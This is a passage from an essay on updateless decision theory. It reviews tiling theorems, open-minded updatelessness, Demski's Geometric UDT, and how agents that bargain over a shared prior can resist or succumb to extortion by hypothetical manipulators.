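Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched proofs of several such theorems in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. Their first theorem covers the version of updateless choice that picks a complete policy at once, and assumes that a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it. For example, a robot that would rewire itself with a soldering iron can pretend to do so and then act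 as the rewired robot would. The two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since an agent that chooses all its responses in one calculation never has to trust its later decisions. Their second theorem covers Dai's original version, which chooses one response at a time. It also assumes that if some other policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each act in that policy looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" about the agent's trust in its own decisions.

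In the third theorem, the agent knows what rule it will use later but not which acts the rule will select. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must be able to estimate the value of its best later choice before it knows what that choice is. The paper compares this to a chess player who knows how good her next move will be before she has found it.

These results weaken Demski's reply to his opponent. They apply to updateless agents but not to agents that update late, so under their assumptions they support the view that updateless choice is more stable. But the agents in the theorems judge self-modification by their own prior, and stability is no advantage if the prior is bad. Lizard World satisfies the first theorem's assumption, because the lizards respond to the agent's policy and not to how the agent arrived at it. An agent with a 50% prior on Lizard World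 could therefore refuse Omega forever and never see anything to repair. An agent that keeps giving in to a threat could also see nothing to repair.

*Understanding Trust* also explains that an agent can have a very poor starting point. If it is still working out the logical consequences of its beliefs, it may begin with almost any opinion about mathematics, so the commitments it would have made then are close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous, and they illustrate this with another mugging.

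Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails to an agent that would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. In one version, Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after seeing the same tosses. The agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, the reward depends on how likely the agent is to pay, averaged over every sequence of practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should ignore the tosses and pay as if the coin were fair.

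An updateless agent thus uses a piece of evidence when its predictor uses it too. This is a problem for a target of extortion, because manipulators can choose which predictions to act on. If they punish an agent for what it would do on Earth regardless of whether it knows it is on Earth, that knowledge does not protect it.

### Revising the prior when a new possibility comes to mind

So far, the agent's prior has included every relevant possibility, even if the weights were poor. But an agent may commit itself before it has thought of some possibility, especially in a commitment race. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), ask what the agent should do when it later thinks of that possibility.

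A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. This is unwise and may be impossible, since the discovery might be that the rules forbid the planned move. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy by that prior among those consistent with its past actions. This differs from updating on evidence, which only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already recognises, because the new prior covers a larger set of possibilities.

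Macé and colleagues illustrate the idea with Chicken. A predictor moves first, either swerving or going straight, and Alice sees its move before choosing hers. A normal predictor predicts her whole policy and responds in its own best interest. A crazy predictor always goes straight. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash.

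If Alice's policy is to always go straight, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her. If she meets a crazy predictor with probability p, her expected payoff is −10p. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor goes straight, both types go straight and she gets −1. Swerving is therefore better when p is above 1/10.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to go straight and expects any predictor to swerve. When one goes straight instead, the possibility of a crazy predictor occurs to her. If she thinks she should have given the two types equal probability from the start, her options look like this.

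| Alice's policy after the discovery | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight anyway | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice swerves, which saves her from the crash if the predictor really is crazy. But a normal predictor can foresee this, so it goes straight in order to make her think of crazy predictors, and she swerves. If she had been closed-minded, the same predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

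Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best move is to make it aware of something that leads it to adopt a worse policy against that adversary. In this game, Alice can avoid exploitation only by going straight whatever happens. When p is above 1/10, that policy isn't optimal by her revised prior, so no policy is both unexploitable and optimal in advance. They also define a more guarded agent, which revises its policy only if the revision wouldn't make it exploitable. That agent goes straight, accepting a 50% chance of a crash to avoid a loss of 1.

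They prefer the version that is optimal in advance, which seems right for Alice's problem. If she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of her in the same way. So being open-minded leaves her no worse off than if she had known.

A critic of the proposal objected that the commitment race could start again. Agents would adopt strange strategies to make others consider those strategies, and open-minded opponents would then revise their priors and give in. The comparison with a fully informed Alice doesn't answer this objection, because the number of crazy predictors may depend on how much agents gain by being crazy. If targets always swerve once they have thought of crazy predictors, more agents have a reason to become crazy, and the correct value of p rises.

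An open-minded agent might also decide to close its mind. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do so only if staying open-minded took more computation, if it feared coming to hold beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others treated closed-minded agents differently. The last two conditions look quite likely for a target of extortion. An agent that expects manipulators to exploit its later discoveries has a reason to stop making them, and a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

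### Raising new possibilities on purpose

An agent that could use the universal prior exactly would never think of a new computable world, since the prior already includes every one, but any real bargainer can consider only a few of them. Suppose A and B have agreed to use the universal prior and are about to take half the unit each, but haven't yet thought of the manipulators who would harm A if the talks failed. If A then thinks of the manipulators and is open-minded, it gives their world a weight of 0.02 and accepts 0.40, so thinking of them has reduced its share by a fifth.

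The manipulators can't send A a message from another world, but B can mention them, and B gains 0.10 by doing so. A can reply by describing a second group that would harm B. If that group has a weight of 0.005, A's share recovers to 0.42. Each party therefore gains by searching the prior for groups that would harm the other, and whoever searches better gets a better deal. Even without B's help, manipulators have an advantage if they are easy to think of, for example because their values are common or their world is simple.

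The result then depends on how much weight a new possibility should get. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities unchanged when a new one appears. It doesn't determine the new one's probability, and some philosophers reject even the fixed ratios, since a discovery may be relevant to how the old possibilities compare. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of principle open, but suggest that Alice might consider what evolutionary processes could have shaped her opponents and which strategies those would produce. A has no comparable knowledge of how manipulators arise in worlds it has never seen, so it would have to rely on the uncertain bit counts.

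Open-mindedness can help A too. Macé and colleagues think it plausible that agents should reconsider their commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors. If A found a good argument that the manipulators' world should have had a weight of 0.001, an open-minded A could use that figure and get about 0.49, but a closed-minded A that had committed to 0.02 could not. The proposal therefore works well when the new ideas come from honest inquiry, but badly when an opponent selects them.

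### Letting the hypotheses bargain

In the endless mugging, the agent sacrifices one possible world entirely for another. In 2024, Demski sketched a way to prevent this, following a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor. The agent treats the possible worlds as parties to a negotiation and looks for a policy that is fair to all of them. Suppose Omega will call five times and the agent has $500. If the agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails, it should agree twice. That leaves $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, with a product of 6.15 million. Agreeing three times gives 6.1 million, and agreeing every time gives zero, because the agent on tails has nothing left.

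Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) turns this into a definite proposal. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out what each one would expect if the agent simply updated on its evidence. These values are the disagreement point. It then applies the Nash bargaining solution, which means choosing the policy π that maximises

Π [E_i(π) − E_i(π₀)], multiplied over all hypotheses i,

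where E_i(π) is the expected utility of π if hypothesis i is true and π₀ is the updateful policy. A commenter pointed out that the product is also positive when two hypotheses both lose, so the agent must consider only policies that leave no hypothesis below its disagreement point.

The main example is the earlier choice between rainbows and puppies at even odds, with nosy-neighbour hypotheses that care equally about both worlds.

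| Policy | Value if rainbows matter | Value if puppies matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| In each world, whichever is valuable there | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An ordinary updateless agent makes rainbows everywhere, but an updateful agent makes rainbows or puppies, whichever is valuable, which sets the disagreement point at 100 for the rainbow hypothesis and 90 for the puppy hypothesis. Making rainbows everywhere would leave the puppy hypothesis 90 below that point, and making puppies everywhere would leave the rainbow hypothesis 100 below it. No policy here improves on the disagreement point for both, so the agent settles for that point, an average of 95. In other cases, both hypotheses can gain by trading, for instance if rainbows are easier to make in one world and puppies in the other.

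The result is still the best policy under *some* prior. Here that prior gives rainbows about 47% and puppies about 53%, which makes all three policies equally good. Demski calls it the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior the agent started with. Unlike the fair prior, the honest prior can lead the agent to ignore the correct hypothesis completely, even with overwhelming evidence for it. Demski thinks the same method would work for an agent that is unsure which prior is correct.

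A critic in the comments on *Geometric UDT* thought the agent was right to make rainbows everywhere. The critic argued that if the values under each hypothesis don't depend on which world the agent is in, finding out is pointless, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed, provided the even odds fully describe what people want. But if the odds express uncertainty about values that people really have, he would rather have an agent guaranteed to do well by those values, whichever they are. Bargainers who adopt a shared prior as a compromise are in something like the second situation.

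The method fails when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Suppose puppies are good under one hypothesis and equally bad under another. Neither hypothesis can gain without leaving the other below its disagreement point, so both gains are zero, and so is the whole product. If two further hypotheses could each gain 5 from a trade, the product is 5 × 5 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as with no trade, so the agent has no reason to make it. The usual weighted form of the Nash solution gives each gain an exponent that reflects the party's weight, but zero to any positive power is still zero. Demski says that if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which he expects to be common with machine learning, no trade can benefit everyone. He suggests that the agent might then look for a policy that is best for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes human values.

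### Whether manipulators get a seat at the table

A hypothesis that contains manipulators takes part in this bargain like any other. It represents the agent's own interests if the manipulators' world is real, but the manipulators can influence those interests by making threats.

The single agent loses 0.1 by complying with a demand and faces a harm of 10 if it refuses. An updateful agent refuses if the evidence has ruled out the manipulators' world, so the disagreement point is then 0 for the real world and −10 for the manipulators' world. Complying would leave the real world at −0.1, below its disagreement point, so the bargaining agent refuses, and would do so even if the harm were a million. An ordinary updateless agent with these figures complies when the manipulators' world has a weight above 0.0099, so the bargain has the same effect as lowering that weight from 0.02 to something below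 0.0099. This protects the agent better than a cap on harm or a delay in updating.

It weakens if the two hypotheses can trade. Suppose the agent can take an action in the manipulators' world that loses 1 there but gains 0.3 according to the real-world hypothesis. If it takes this action and also complies with the demand, the real-world hypothesis ends up at 0.2 and the other at −1. Both outcomes are better than the disagreement point, so the agent accepts the deal and the manipulators get what they asked for. The 0.3 gain compensates the real-world hypothesis for the loss from complying, and a larger threat would make the agent willing to offer more compensation.

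The protection also depends on what an updateful agent would do. If the manipulators simulate the agent and match all its observations, their world keeps its weight of 0.02 after updating. An updateful agent that is certain that refusing brings punishment then gives in, so giving in becomes the disagreement point. Refusing would leave the manipulators' world 10 below that point, which the method doesn't allow. Even if the manipulators would leave a firm refuser alone, refusing would save 0.1 in the real world but gain nothing in theirs, so the product would again be zero and the agent would have no incentive to switch.

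The lizards do even better, because an updateful agent already refuses Omega and the disagreement point therefore includes their reward. Paying Omega would forfeit that reward and leave the Lizard World hypothesis below its guaranteed minimum, so Lizard World can block the payment even if its weight is only one in a million. An ordinary updateless agent would ignore the lizards at that weight unless their reward was worth billions of dollars. Manipulators who want to stop the agent from improving on updateful behaviour can use the same method. They only have to punish it for every gain it makes in the real world, and a prior over all computable worlds will include some where this happens. A winning coalition could leave such worlds out, but somebody would have to decide which hypotheses to admit, which is as hard as deciding which worlds to exclude from a prior.

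The agent must also decide what counts as a single hypothesis. With the universal prior, the obvious choice is one hypothesis per program. But if the coin in the original mugging is deterministic, this makes heads and tails separate parties, and the tails party loses $100 and gets nothing. The agent therefore refuses to pay Omega and loses the main benefit of being updateless. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* had already noted this difficulty. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, paying has an expected value of $4,950 under that hypothesis, so the agent pays. But within one hypothesis, the agent weighs worlds by their prior odds, so any manipulators' world that shares a hypothesis with the real world regains its full influence. The agent needs a division that keeps both results of a coin toss together but separates the real world from any manipulators' world, and nobody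 has yet said how to make one.

A and B could adopt a similar guarantee, that neither gets less in the real world than it would by bargaining from its current beliefs. In the earlier example, that bargaining would have split the unit evenly, so the guarantee would secure half for each and the threat against A would achieve nothing. But A and B turned to a shared prior because bargaining from current beliefs can go badly. If it would have ended in a crash, the guarantee only ensures that A does no worse than a crash, and the manipulators can still influence how A and B divide the gains from avoiding one.
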